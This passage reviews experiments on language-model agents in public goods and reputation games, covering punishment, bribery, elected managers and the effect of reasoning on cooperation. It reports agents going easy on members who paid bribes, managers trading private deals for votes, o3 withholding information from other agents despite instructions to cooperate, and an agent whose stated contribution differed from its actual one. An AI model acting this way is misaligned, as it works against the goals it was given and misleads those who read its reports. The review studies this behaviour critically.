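Imitation could supply that reason if punishers do well enough to be copied. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated a simple version of this in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Ten rule-following agents shared a stock that regrew, inspected each other at random and fined anyone who took more than the group's limit. They also copied peers who had done better. When the researchers switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation and the stock declined faster than in groups that kept it. But agents copied only the willingness to inspect, not the willingness to punish, so imitation could erode enforcement only indirectly. This makes the simulation a weak test of whether punishers survive.

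None of these environments closely resembles a game with a known last round. Episodes are long, at a thousand steps, the agents' inputs don't include a countdown, and an agent can fire its beam at any time, not only after everyone has contributed.

### Language models in the standard game

Teo ran the same tuned Qwen 2.5 models with and without a punishment stage, in which players could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player, the usual ratio. The table shows average contributions in the final round. The last column shows the change in punishment received for each extra token a player contributed, so a negative number means that low contributors were punished more, as they should be.

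| Player | Without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | |

People's final contributions rise by about 12 tokens when they can punish. The models' contributions fell at every model size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Teo gives no margins of error for these differences, so the smallest may well be noise, but the models clearly showed nothing like the human rise.

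Three of the models punished high contributors more than low contributors. For the 1.5B model, contributing an extra token brought 0.62 more punishment. Even if that figure counts tokens removed rather than punishment points, it doubles the loss from contributing a token, from 0.6 to about 1.2. Revenge doesn't seem to be the reason. The punishment an agent received in one round was almost unrelated to how much it gave out in the next, and two of the models punished high contributors in round one, before anyone had been punished.

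Bad targeting can't be the full explanation, however. The 3B model, whose contributions fell the most, punished without regard to what others gave, but the 32B model punished low contributors and its contributions still didn't rise. If the slope counts points, the 32B model assigned 0.25 punishment points for each token withheld, more than the 0.2 needed to deter withholding.

The prompts may have a simpler problem. When Teo's models decide how much to contribute, the printed instructions describe the pot, the private account and the earlier contributions but don't mention punishment. The models learn about it only afterwards, when the next prompt asks them to assign points. The threat of punishment can't deter models that don't know about it. At most, they could have noticed that they earned less than the contributions implied.

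Teo also changed the name of the sanction without changing its price. With the 14B model, final contributions averaged 10.7 tokens when the prompt used the word "punishment" and 5.9 when it used "points". With the 7B model, calling the sanction a "fee" gave 16.0 tokens, slightly more than with no punishment stage at all. Because harsher words did not consistently lower contributions, Teo attributes the fall to the cost of the sanction. That conclusion seems premature, because the cost was the same under all four names, yet changing the name shifted contributions by up to 4.8 tokens, twice the largest fall Teo attributes to cost.

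The models may also have punished more than was recorded, as Teo points out, because the software counted any reply it could not read as a decision not to punish.

### The heaviest punishers

Bin Tareaf found a larger effect across more model families. Final-round contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 0.53 of the endowment, or more than 10 tokens. In the typical model, agents bought punishment in 97 percent of games and spent 2.5 points each per round. At that rate, a group of four spends 10 points a round and destroys another 30, losing 40 in total. Full contribution adds 48 to a group's earnings, so punishment on this scale would use up most of the benefit even if it made everyone contribute fully.

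Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 across 11 models. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished, and their contributions didn't change.

Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents respond to being punished in the opposite way to people. The correlation fits this but doesn't establish it, because the cause could also run the other way. When contributions fall for some other reason, the group has more free-riders to punish. The two models that never punished are not much help either. In the plain game, the copies of each model all gave the same fixed amount. If they did so with the punishment stage too, nobody ever stood out as a free-rider. (Qwen3-4B was just as uniform in the plain game, but it did buy punishment when it could, which looks like a reflex.)

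These models also had little room to improve, because eight of the eleven already contributed at least 78 percent of the endowment in round ten without punishment. In human groups, punishment counters a decline in contributions that most of these models never go through. A fairer test would start with models that free-ride when there is no punishment.

### Talking and voting

Communication might help, since agents could agree on a standard before anyone enforces it. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four larger open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, played together in a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Letting them exchange messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent of the endowment, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens.

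Higher contributions raise a group's earnings in this game, so the loss must have come from punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents who signalled good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. Some of the gap may be chance, because a control group that seems to have played the same game without messages earned 211.7. That is still more than 184.4, so it doesn't make the result with communication look any better.

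In another version with a larger multiplier, all agents contributed everything. Each agent got back a full token for every token it put in the pot, so it lost nothing by contributing and the game was no longer a dilemma.

In one piece of written reasoning from these games, a DeepSeek agent noticed that one player had given 10 tokens when others gave 12 to 15, and decided to spend 1 token to remove 3 from that player. TheLLM's penalty was about the right size, although Madmoun and Lahlou count the decision as a rule applied too mechanically. Giving 2 to 5 tokens less saves a player between 1.2 and 3 tokens, so a loss of 3 is close to the smallest penalty that would deter it. If most of the agents had punished like this, the group would have lost less.

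Gupta and colleagues gave language models a more formal way to agree. After each round of fishing from a shared lake, every agent proposed a norm in plain language, the group voted, and the winning text appeared in everyone's next prompt. Agents could also pay to punish each other, and decided for themselves who had broken the norm. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, the first agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed.

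| Agents could | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither vote nor learn from successful peers | 16.2 |
| Only learn from successful peers | 17.6 |
| Only vote on a norm | 27.1 |

Voting alone helped most, particularly when the agents started with selfish instructions. Those groups lasted 38.2 rounds on average. Voting helped GPT-4o much less than it helped DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, the other two models compared. An agreed norm might work because agents use it to decide whom to punish, or simply because they use it to decide how much to take. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because language-model agents could punish in every version.

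### One player with the power to punish

Groups of people often hand enforcement to one person, which removes the temptation to leave it to somebody else. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this with five agents who each received 20 tokens in a game with m = 0.32. One of them, the manager, could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, each removing 3 tokens, and another 10 on rewards, each adding 3.

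A worker in this game gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing, so a manager needs to spend 5 tokens of its own earnings to deter one free-rider, and it can deter two at a time. A manager that turns a free-rider into a full contributor gets back 6.4 tokens a round, so even a selfish manager has a reason to punish when more rounds remain.

In the headline result, Grok 3 contributed in 16 percent of cases without a manager and in 100 percent with one. Most of this increase is probably due to communication, because the groups with a manager could exchange messages and the groups in the 16 percent baseline couldn't. In another experiment, which had no manager, letting agents send public messages raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 percent. Communication probably explains most of the effect for Qwen Plus too, since the model contributed in 56 to 76 percent of cases under a manager and in 62 percent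 with full communication and no manager.

A better comparison comes from groups that mixed five different models and could talk freely, both with and without an elected manager. With a manager, agents contributed in 99 to 100 percent of cases. Without one, the rate was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen, but only half a point lower in the mix that left it out. This is decent evidence that a manager helps when the group has a persistent free-rider, although each version had only about five runs, and the manager could reward as well as punish.

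All these percentages count any contribution above zero, so they don't show how much workers gave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 workers contributed in every round under every manager, but they gave only 10 tokens under a Qwen manager and nearly 20 under a Claude or Grok manager.

When managers received a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals in exchange for votes, and Qwen's deals more than doubled, from 12 to 26 per 100 agent-rounds. Claude was already making about 20 without a salary. Only GPT-4o's rate stayed the same, at zero. Voters in single-model groups never replaced their first elected manager in 27 elections.

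### Paying off the enforcer

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, studied corruption directly, using newer models and a "bribery game" adapted from one that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had run with people. Five copies of GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 played 15 rounds with 10 points each per round. One copy, the leader, could fine the others without spending its own points. In some versions, the others could also offer the leader private payments, and the leader could take a payment and still impose the fine.

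GPT-5.6 Luna leaders went easy on members who paid. The table shows the average fine for members who contributed nothing.

| Leader's instructions | No payment offered | Payment offered |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

A member who withheld all 10 points gained 7, 5 or 3 points when m was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, respectively. A fine of 7.7 points would deter free-riding at all three values of m, but a fine of 1.8 points would not deter it at any of them. A member could therefore pay a small bribe and still profit from free-riding. Allowing payments lowered group earnings by 8.4 percent under leaders with selfish instructions and by about 6 percent under the other leaders.

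Leaders who put the group first fined members only 2.3 points on average, even those who offered nothing, which is too little to deter anyone. Yet their groups earned the most, about 92 points a round, compared with 50 with no contributions and no fines. Fines may still have been large in the games where they mattered most, but fear of the leader doesn't seem to be the main reason these members contributed.

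Claude Haiku 5.5 had the opposite problem. Baltaji and Varshney found that its leaders often fined too much, which reduced the gains from cooperation. Members rarely offered bribes, and leaders rarely rewarded those who did. Before any payments were possible, groups earned 83 points a round when the leader had selfish instructions and 66 when its instructions put the group first.

Publishing the record of contributions, offers and fines didn't fix either problem. When Baltaji and Varshney added a scripted member who never contributed and offered the leader 1 point every round, showing everyone the record lowered earnings further in five of the six combinations of model and instructions. In the GPT-5.6 Luna groups, other members saw that bribery worked and copied it, making roughly 9 to 16 times as many offers. A public record helps only if somebody can act on it, and these members couldn't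 replace the leader.

Every version of this experiment included fines, so we can't tell from it whether fines raise contributions. The results do suggest that newer models respond to losing points. In games with the scripted free-rider, GPT-5.6 Luna members who had offered a bribe and were fined anyway gave between 0.7 and 5.6 points more in the next round, depending on the version. Some of this increase would be expected even if the fine had no effect, because a member who has just given nothing can't give less.

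### Why it fails, and how to find out

Several of the small models target punishment poorly, and GPT-5.6 Luna's favouritism towards those who pay is a version of the same problem. Poor targeting explains why an agent would see no advantage in contributing, but it doesn't explain why contributions fell in Teo's 3B model, which punished everyone alike, or why they failed to rise in the 32B model, which punished the right players.

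The cost of punishment is a good explanation for low earnings but a weaker one for low contributions. In the standard game every player gets a fresh 20 tokens each round, so an agent that lost tokens in round four can still contribute all 20 in round five. The loss gives it no reason to contribute less, unless it is reacting to poor results in general.

Models may not respond to being punished, but this possibility is the hardest to judge because hardly anyone has tested it separately. In all these experiments, the models both punish and are punished, so a bad outcome could come from how they punish or from how they respond to punishment.

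Scripted partners would separate the two. One model would play ten rounds with three programs that always contribute 20 tokens, and the prompt would ask it to earn as many tokens as possible. The programs would treat it differently in each version:

| What the programs do | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Announce that each will spend 2 tokens on anyone who gives less than 20, and do so every round | If the model still withholds, it isn't responding to a clear threat |
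| Do the same without announcing it | If the model starts contributing after a few rounds, it can learn from being punished |
| Take 6 tokens every round, whatever the model gives | If it gives less than with no punishment at all, lost earnings alone are enough to discourage it |
| Punish only when the model gives more than half | If contributions fall as they did in self-play, bad targeting could explain those results |

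Under the announced threat, a free-rider earns 44 − 18 = 26 tokens, less than the 32 it would earn by contributing, so a capable selfish agent should contribute in every round, including the last. The experimenters could then announce that the programs will punish only in rounds one to nine. An agent that contributes in those nine rounds and withholds in the tenth is responding to the threat. If it also contributes in round ten, something other than the threat is keeping its contributions up.

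Finally, four copies of the same model should play with the punishment stage, once choosing the punishments themselves and once with software applying the announced rule. If contributions rise only when the software applies the rule, the models respond to the threat of punishment but don't punish reliably enough to keep contributions up themselves.

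## Does stronger reasoning make agents free-ride?

Chat models often contribute generously in social dilemmas, while models trained to reason at length often keep their tokens. Some researchers argue that reasoning models follow incentives more closely, so they cooperate when it raises their own payoff and withhold when it doesn't. This explanation fits more of the evidence than other researchers' conclusion that better reasoning makes language models less cooperative. However, the models had a good deal of help in the main experiment that supports the incentive explanation.

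### A choice between two groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups. Only members of one group could reward or punish each other after contributing. Each agent received 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the game multiplied each group's pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among its members. Everyone also received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away the usual 3. Each agent earned 52 tokens in a round if everyone contributed fully, and 40 if nobody did.

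The prompts didn't include a goal or the total number of rounds. Agents saw the results of the last five rounds, but the software renumbered the players every round, so they couldn't track a particular free-rider.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of choices for the sanctioning group | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
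| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The first four are chat models and the rest are reasoning models. Llama contributed 94 percent of its tokens, while the five reasoning entries averaged 48 percent.

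The researchers sorted the models into four patterns. All four chat models became more cooperative over time. o1-mini became less cooperative until its contributions collapsed. o3-mini at low and medium effort hardly changed, usually giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between contributing and withholding.

Each agent had to justify its choices in writing. One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in round one, gave 10 tokens, and ended the round with about −11 after the others punished it. It then moved to the other group and explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

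The table supports a difference between these chat models and these reasoning models, but not the idea that more reasoning leads to more free-riding. Only one of the five reasoning entries moved steadily toward free-riding. o3-mini's average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as reasoning effort increased. However, the high-effort figure comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's, and it averages contributions that were split between generous and very low.

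o1-mini's free-riding wasn't good selfish play either. By the rules in the prompt, an agent alone in its group gets back 1.6 tokens for every token it contributes. When everyone else free-rides in the group without sanctions, a selfish agent does better by moving to the empty group and contributing everything, which earns 52 tokens instead of 40. An o1-preview agent worked this out in round 14.

Llama's contributions may also be partly due to a mistake. One Llama agent's stated reason for contributing everything was to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to its owner, so contributing everything lowers an agent's own payoff unless other members reward contributors enough to make up the difference. Both models' stated goal was their own payoff, though the prompt contained no instruction to pursue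 it.

The agents' written justifications don't reliably show what drives their choices. In the last round, an o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10. Wording also affected contributions. In one run, o1-mini's share of very low contributions fell from 69 to 46 percent when the researchers described the game as a community project.

### Adding steps to one model

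Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested the claim more directly by changing how much one model reasoned. GPT-4o played one round of a four-player game in which each player either contributed 100 points or kept them. The game doubled the contributions and shared them equally, so a player who contributed ended up with 50 points fewer than if they had kept them.

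GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to write out five or six steps first, its contribution rate fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps the rate was 33 percent. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate by 58 percent.

This is good evidence that extra steps can change the answer, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. In one trial, the steps that GPT-4o generated for itself ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", a goal the original prompt hadn't mentioned. A request to reconsider may also suggest to a model that its first answer was wrong. Nearly all the first answers were to contribute, so almost any change of mind would lower the contribution rate. Testing reflection on a model that starts by withholding would show whether reflection makes models more selfish or simply reverses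 their answers.

Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models. The table shows how often each model contributed in the public goods game and cooperated in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, out of 100 trials.

| Without and with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 and 20 | 95 and 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 and 2 | 96 and 3 |
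| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 and 93 | 100 and 96 |

Only the Claude row compares a model with itself, and its drop is by far the smallest among the models that started out cooperative. The other pairs also differ in how their developers trained them. Without any special reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 mostly withheld its contributions, though it contributed 72 percent of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita's game.

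o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to pay for punishment. When one player had taken points from another, o1 paid 6 points to remove 30 from the taker in 59 percent of trials, compared with 98 percent for GPT-4o. That fits a model that is trying to keep its points, but DeepSeek-R1 punished slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 in this game, so the pattern isn't general.

A repeated game is a better test than a single round, where agents would withhold under either account. Li and Shirado had four copies of o1 play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. The copies contributed only about 20 percent of the time throughout, while four copies of GPT-4o nearly always contributed. With these payoffs, contributing until somebody withholds is an equilibrium if players think another round is at least one third likely, so the o1 agents missed an opportunity that a far-sighted selfish player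 could have taken. But mutual withholding is also an equilibrium, and the prompt contained no instruction to think beyond the current round.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed the dilemma. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. An agent could ask for a piece, and the holder could send a copy at no cost while keeping the original. Agents earned money only from their own tasks, but their instructions were to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

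A simple program completed about 204 tasks by always asking for the pieces it needed, sending the pieces others requested and submitting finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues measured each model against this maximum. To find out where models fell short, they also automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the requests, so performance depended mainly on whether agents sent what others needed. In the other, software answered every request, so performance depended on whether agents asked for the right pieces and submitted finished tasks.

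| Model | Normal game | Software asks | Software sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 did almost perfectly when it didn't have to send anything, so it clearly understood the tasks. It often failed to help, and 39 percent of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or bargain with it. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. A bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half the maximum.

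Yadav and colleagues interpret low scores in the "software asks" column as a failure to cooperate. This is convincing for o3, whose notes support it, but less so for o3-mini, which answered 95 percent of requests in the normal game yet produced two thirds less when software made the requests. Automatic requests should only help a model that is willing to send pieces. But the software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, and o3-mini may have handled that many messages badly.

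This experiment is about withholding help rather than free-riding, because o3 gained nothing by keeping information to itself. Neither careful pursuit of its own earnings nor the stated goal can explain why it did so. A better explanation is that o3 bargained out of habit, even though there was nothing to bargain for. Reasoning ability doesn't explain the ranking either, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and came first. Across the eight models, scores on a public leaderboard of general capability were almost unrelated to the number of tasks completed.

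### Gossip and the value of a reputation

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the case for incentives. They used games in which an agent never meets the same partner twice, so the agent it helps can't return the favour. Helping can pay off only if others hear of it and help the agent later, which game theorists call indirect reciprocity.

In their donation game, one agent in each pair can pay 1 point to give the other 5. The agents then change partners, and the donor becomes a recipient the next time it plays. Zhu and colleagues derive what selfish players will do in four cases:

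- If everyone knows the last round, backward induction rules out donating, even if all donations are public.
- If the game never ends but only the two partners see what the donor did, again nobody donates, because a good deed can't earn a reputation.
- If the game never ends and everyone sees every donation, donating can be an equilibrium, provided that players care enough about the future.
- If the recipient instead tells everyone what the donor did, donating can be an equilibrium on the same condition. A recipient has no reason to lie, since its message doesn't affect how others treat it.

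Players' concern for the future enters through a discount factor γ, the value today of one point in the next round. A donor that keeps its good name alternates between paying c and receiving b:

value of donating = −c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses loses its good reputation and receives nothing from then on. Donating is therefore at least as good as refusing when γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. Never donating remains an equilibrium in all four cases.

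The second result may not hold in a small population. The proof assumes that a donor's refusal doesn't affect anyone the donor will meet later. But a recipient who gets nothing could refuse the next agent, who could refuse another, until someone refuses the first donor.

In the experiments with gossip, the agent that had just seen its partner's choice picked one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and wrote a public message that all later players could read. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices in a prisoner's dilemma version, where each partner chooses whether to give up 1 point so that the other gets 5. Five agents played ten games in total. Theory allows cooperation only under the conditions in the last column.

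| Model | Known end, no gossip | Known end, gossip | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23 | 84 | 91 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 4 | 5 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

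o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking on cooperated almost exactly where the theory allows it. GPT-4o mini cooperated nearly everywhere. In the endless donation game with gossip, seven of the eight models donated at least 69 percent of the time, and DeepSeek with thinking on always did.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow incentives, while some chat models cooperate even against their incentives. The first claim is well supported. The evidence for the second comes mostly from GPT-4o mini, although Llama 4 Maverick also donated 54 percent of the time in the donation game with a known end and gossip. The division into reasoning and chat models is also questionable. Zhu and colleagues count Kimi-K2-Instruct as a reasoning model, but its developer released it as a model that answers without long thinking, and the name of Qwen3-235B-Instruct suggests that it does too.

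The two DeepSeek rows avoid this problem, since they show one model with thinking on and off. Thinking made no real difference where cooperating wasn't in the agent's interest, and raised cooperation from 68 to 100 percent where it was. The same model also played the sellers in a simulated market. When buyers could post public reviews, sellers offered high quality 99 percent of the time with thinking on and 71 percent with it off. Without reviews, the figures were 11 and 17 percent.

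Changing the discount factor gave a similar result. At γ = 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, DeepSeek with thinking on never donated and o4-mini donated 1 percent of the time, while GPT-4o mini always donated. At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek's explanation valued cooperating at about 2 points and defecting once at about −0.333. The formula gives exactly 2 for donating, and the figure for defecting is correct for an agent that refuses once, then keeps donating but receives nothing. DeepSeek therefore appears to have calculated these values rather than repeated a remembered phrase about reputation.

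### How much the prompt helped

The instructions steered the models heavily towards this result. Zhu and colleagues told each model that it was a "self-interested, far-sighted, rational agent" and should maximise its own discounted reward. In the main version, they also advised it to use backward induction in finite games and to check for profitable one-step deviations in endless ones. They ran the endless games without this advice and found that it helped some weaker models but wasn't the main source of cooperation. This test doesn't show how the models would have played the finite games without the advice.

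In the games with gossip and a known end, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoners cooperated in at most 5 percent of choices over the whole game, compared with 49 to 100 percent in the endless version. Defecting only in the last round couldn't produce so large a gap, so these models acted on the full backward-induction argument, which GPT-5 and the other models in the ordinary ten-round prisoner's dilemma did not. But the four reasoners had just read that they should use the argument, so the result is evidence that they can apply it, not that they would think of it themselves.

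The supposedly endless games also had to stop after ten pairings, because five agents can form only ten pairs and no pair could meet twice. An agent that knew the group's size could have worked out when the game would end.

### What "reasoning" means in each experiment

The experiments disagree partly because they compare different things.

| Experiment | Difference in reasoning | Goal in the prompt | Could selfish players cooperate in equilibrium? |
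|---|---|---|---|
| *Corrupted by Reasoning* | Mostly training; thinking effort within o3-mini | None | Possibly, as the agents didn't know the last round |
| Li and Shirado | Written steps in GPT-4o; thinking on or off in Claude; training in the other pairs | None | Not in one round; possibly in the repeated game |
| Yadav and colleagues | Different models, ranked by general capability | The group's revenue | Yes, since helping was free |
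| Zhu and colleagues | Thinking on or off in DeepSeek; otherwise different models | The agent's own reward | Only in endless games with gossip |

Some papers use "reasoning" even more loosely. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compares Qwen2.5-7B, which it describes as strong at reasoning, with Llama3-8B, which it describes as more intuitive. Players had to contribute to a project for some time before it returned anything, and Qwen free-rode while Llama reached the profitable stage. Both models are small and they come from different developers, so many things besides reasoning could explain the difference.

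The comparisons that keep the model fixed are more informative, but their results differ. Extra reasoning steps sharply reduced GPT-4o's contributions, and step-by-step reasoning sharply reduced Qwen3-8B's cooperation in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma. Thinking slightly reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation. It increased o3-mini's average contributions, and it increased DeepSeek-V3.1's cooperation when reputation made cooperation worthwhile.

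The most plausible explanation is that reasoning weakens a trained habit of contributing and makes the model pursue a goal instead. If the prompt doesn't supply a goal, many models seem to default to maximising their own payoff. Contributions then fall in single-round games, where contributing lowers the model's payoff, and can rise in repeated games with reputations. This explains most of the results, but not o3's refusal to share information for free or o1's low contributions in repeated play, which suggest that models can reason at length and still misjudge which actions are rewarded.

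The newest models in these experiments date from 2025. Affonso tested later ones and found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most last rounds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in none. Strong reasoners from different developers can therefore still behave in opposite ways.

### Changing only the thinking

To isolate thinking time, researchers could take one current model with adjustable thinking and run it at several levels with the same prompt. It would play the standard public goods game with three scripted partners, described in the prompt, who contribute everything until somebody withholds. Each version then has one best plan:

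| Version | Goal in the prompt | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | Own tokens | Withhold |
| Exactly ten rounds | Own tokens | Contribute for nine rounds, then withhold |
| Continuation probability of 0.9 | Own tokens | Contribute in every round |
| Exactly ten rounds | The group's tokens | Contribute in every round |

If more thinking makes models short-sightedly selfish, contributions should fall in all four versions. If it makes them better at following incentives, their play should move towards the best plan for each version. A fifth version with no stated goal would show which goal the model assumes and whether more thinking changes it.

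The effect of training needs a separate test. A developer could save a model just before and after its reasoning training, then have both versions answer the same prompts without writing out any reasoning first. If the later version contributes less, the change came from training rather than from thinking during the game.

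## Does cooperation survive mixed groups and selection?

Many of the experiments so far used copies of one model for every player. Copies share the same habits, so a group can succeed through a shared habit that would fail with different partners. Self-play also can't show whether a model adjusts to the other players or always contributes the same amount, because the others give it nothing to adjust to.

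In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models in a game where a group can lose nearly everything if one payment is missing. They then calculated which model would spread if agents copied those that earned more.

### A target of 120 units

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees what each player paid. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they all lose their remaining money with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

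Huynh and colleagues work out when a set of total payments is a Nash equilibrium, for any p below 1. If the pool falls short, anyone who paid something would have done better to pay nothing. If the pool exceeds 120, somebody could have paid 2 less without missing the target. The remaining case is a pool of exactly 120. A player who paid x then keeps 40 − x. Paying less would make the group miss the target, and the most profitable way to do that is to pay nothing and keep 40 with probability 1 − p. The player therefore has no reason to change if

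40 − x ≥ 40(1 − p), which means x ≤ 40p

If the risk p is below one half, six payments of at most 40p cannot add up to 120, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay, which is also best for the group. Above one half, the group does best by raising exactly 120, but paying nothing is still an equilibrium.

In the last round, even a selfish player can do better by paying, unlike in round ten of the standard public goods game, where withholding always earns 12 more. Suppose all six players have paid 2 in each of nine rounds, so the pool holds 108 and each player has 22 left. A player who expects the other five to pay again can pay 2 and keep 20 for certain, or withhold and lose all 22 with probability p. Paying has the higher expected payoff if p is above one in eleven.

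### Paying when there is no risk

The five models were Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B, both in versions without extended reasoning, along with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They played 3,950 games in four designs:

- Six copies of one model played at eleven risk levels from 0 to 100 percent.
- Six copies played with changed prompts, and in some games also answered questions about which plan would earn more.
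- One model played with five scripted partners.
- Two models shared a group, in every possible split of the six seats.

The table shows results from self-play. The first two columns give average payments per player at zero risk. The last two cover all 110 games per model with the original prompt.

| Model | Zero risk, original prompt | Zero risk, told only own payoff matters | Players paying nothing in round ten | Games reaching 120 |
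|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 46% | 108 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 0% | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 77 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 95% | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 2% | 110 |

At zero risk, a payment costs the payer money and helps nobody, so neither fairness nor caution can explain why four of the models paid. They paid partly because the original prompt didn't give them a goal. The prompt also contained wording such as the group "must" reach the target, but replacing it with neutral wording made little difference.

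At every positive risk, all the models except Grok paid about 20 units. Strong risk aversion could justify paying at a risk of 10 percent, but other evidence suggests the models paid out of habit. When asked separately which plan earned more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers with the risk, yet they kept paying about the same amount. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered made GPT-5.6 Luna respond properly to the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10 percent and 20.1 at 90 percent. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 at both.

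The models responded to their partners. With scripted partners who always contributed 4 units, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 units in total. The best response was to contribute nothing, since these partners reached the target by themselves, but no model did so in any of its 50 games. Early contributions are understandable because a model can't yet predict what its partners will do. Contributions after the pool has reached 120 are harder to justify, and Grok contributed another 16.2 units after that point. Some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, because the prompt listed every contribution but not the total.

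### Two habits in round ten

Qwen3-235B contributed exactly 2 units in 99 percent of its decisions in rounds one to nine, then almost always contributed nothing in round ten. Its groups had typically contributed 108 units after round nine and ended just short of the target. All 110 groups would have reached the target if every player had repeated its round-nine contribution in round ten.

A selfish player would make the last payment only if the group needed it. Across all games with the original prompt, Qwen3-235B skipped that payment 93 percent of the time both when the group needed it and when it didn't. When the pool reached 120 early, the model almost always kept paying in rounds seven to nine, although those payments achieved nothing. Its behaviour therefore depended on the round number rather than the payoffs, much like the remembered ending that Bin Tareaf found in the smaller Qwen3-32B.

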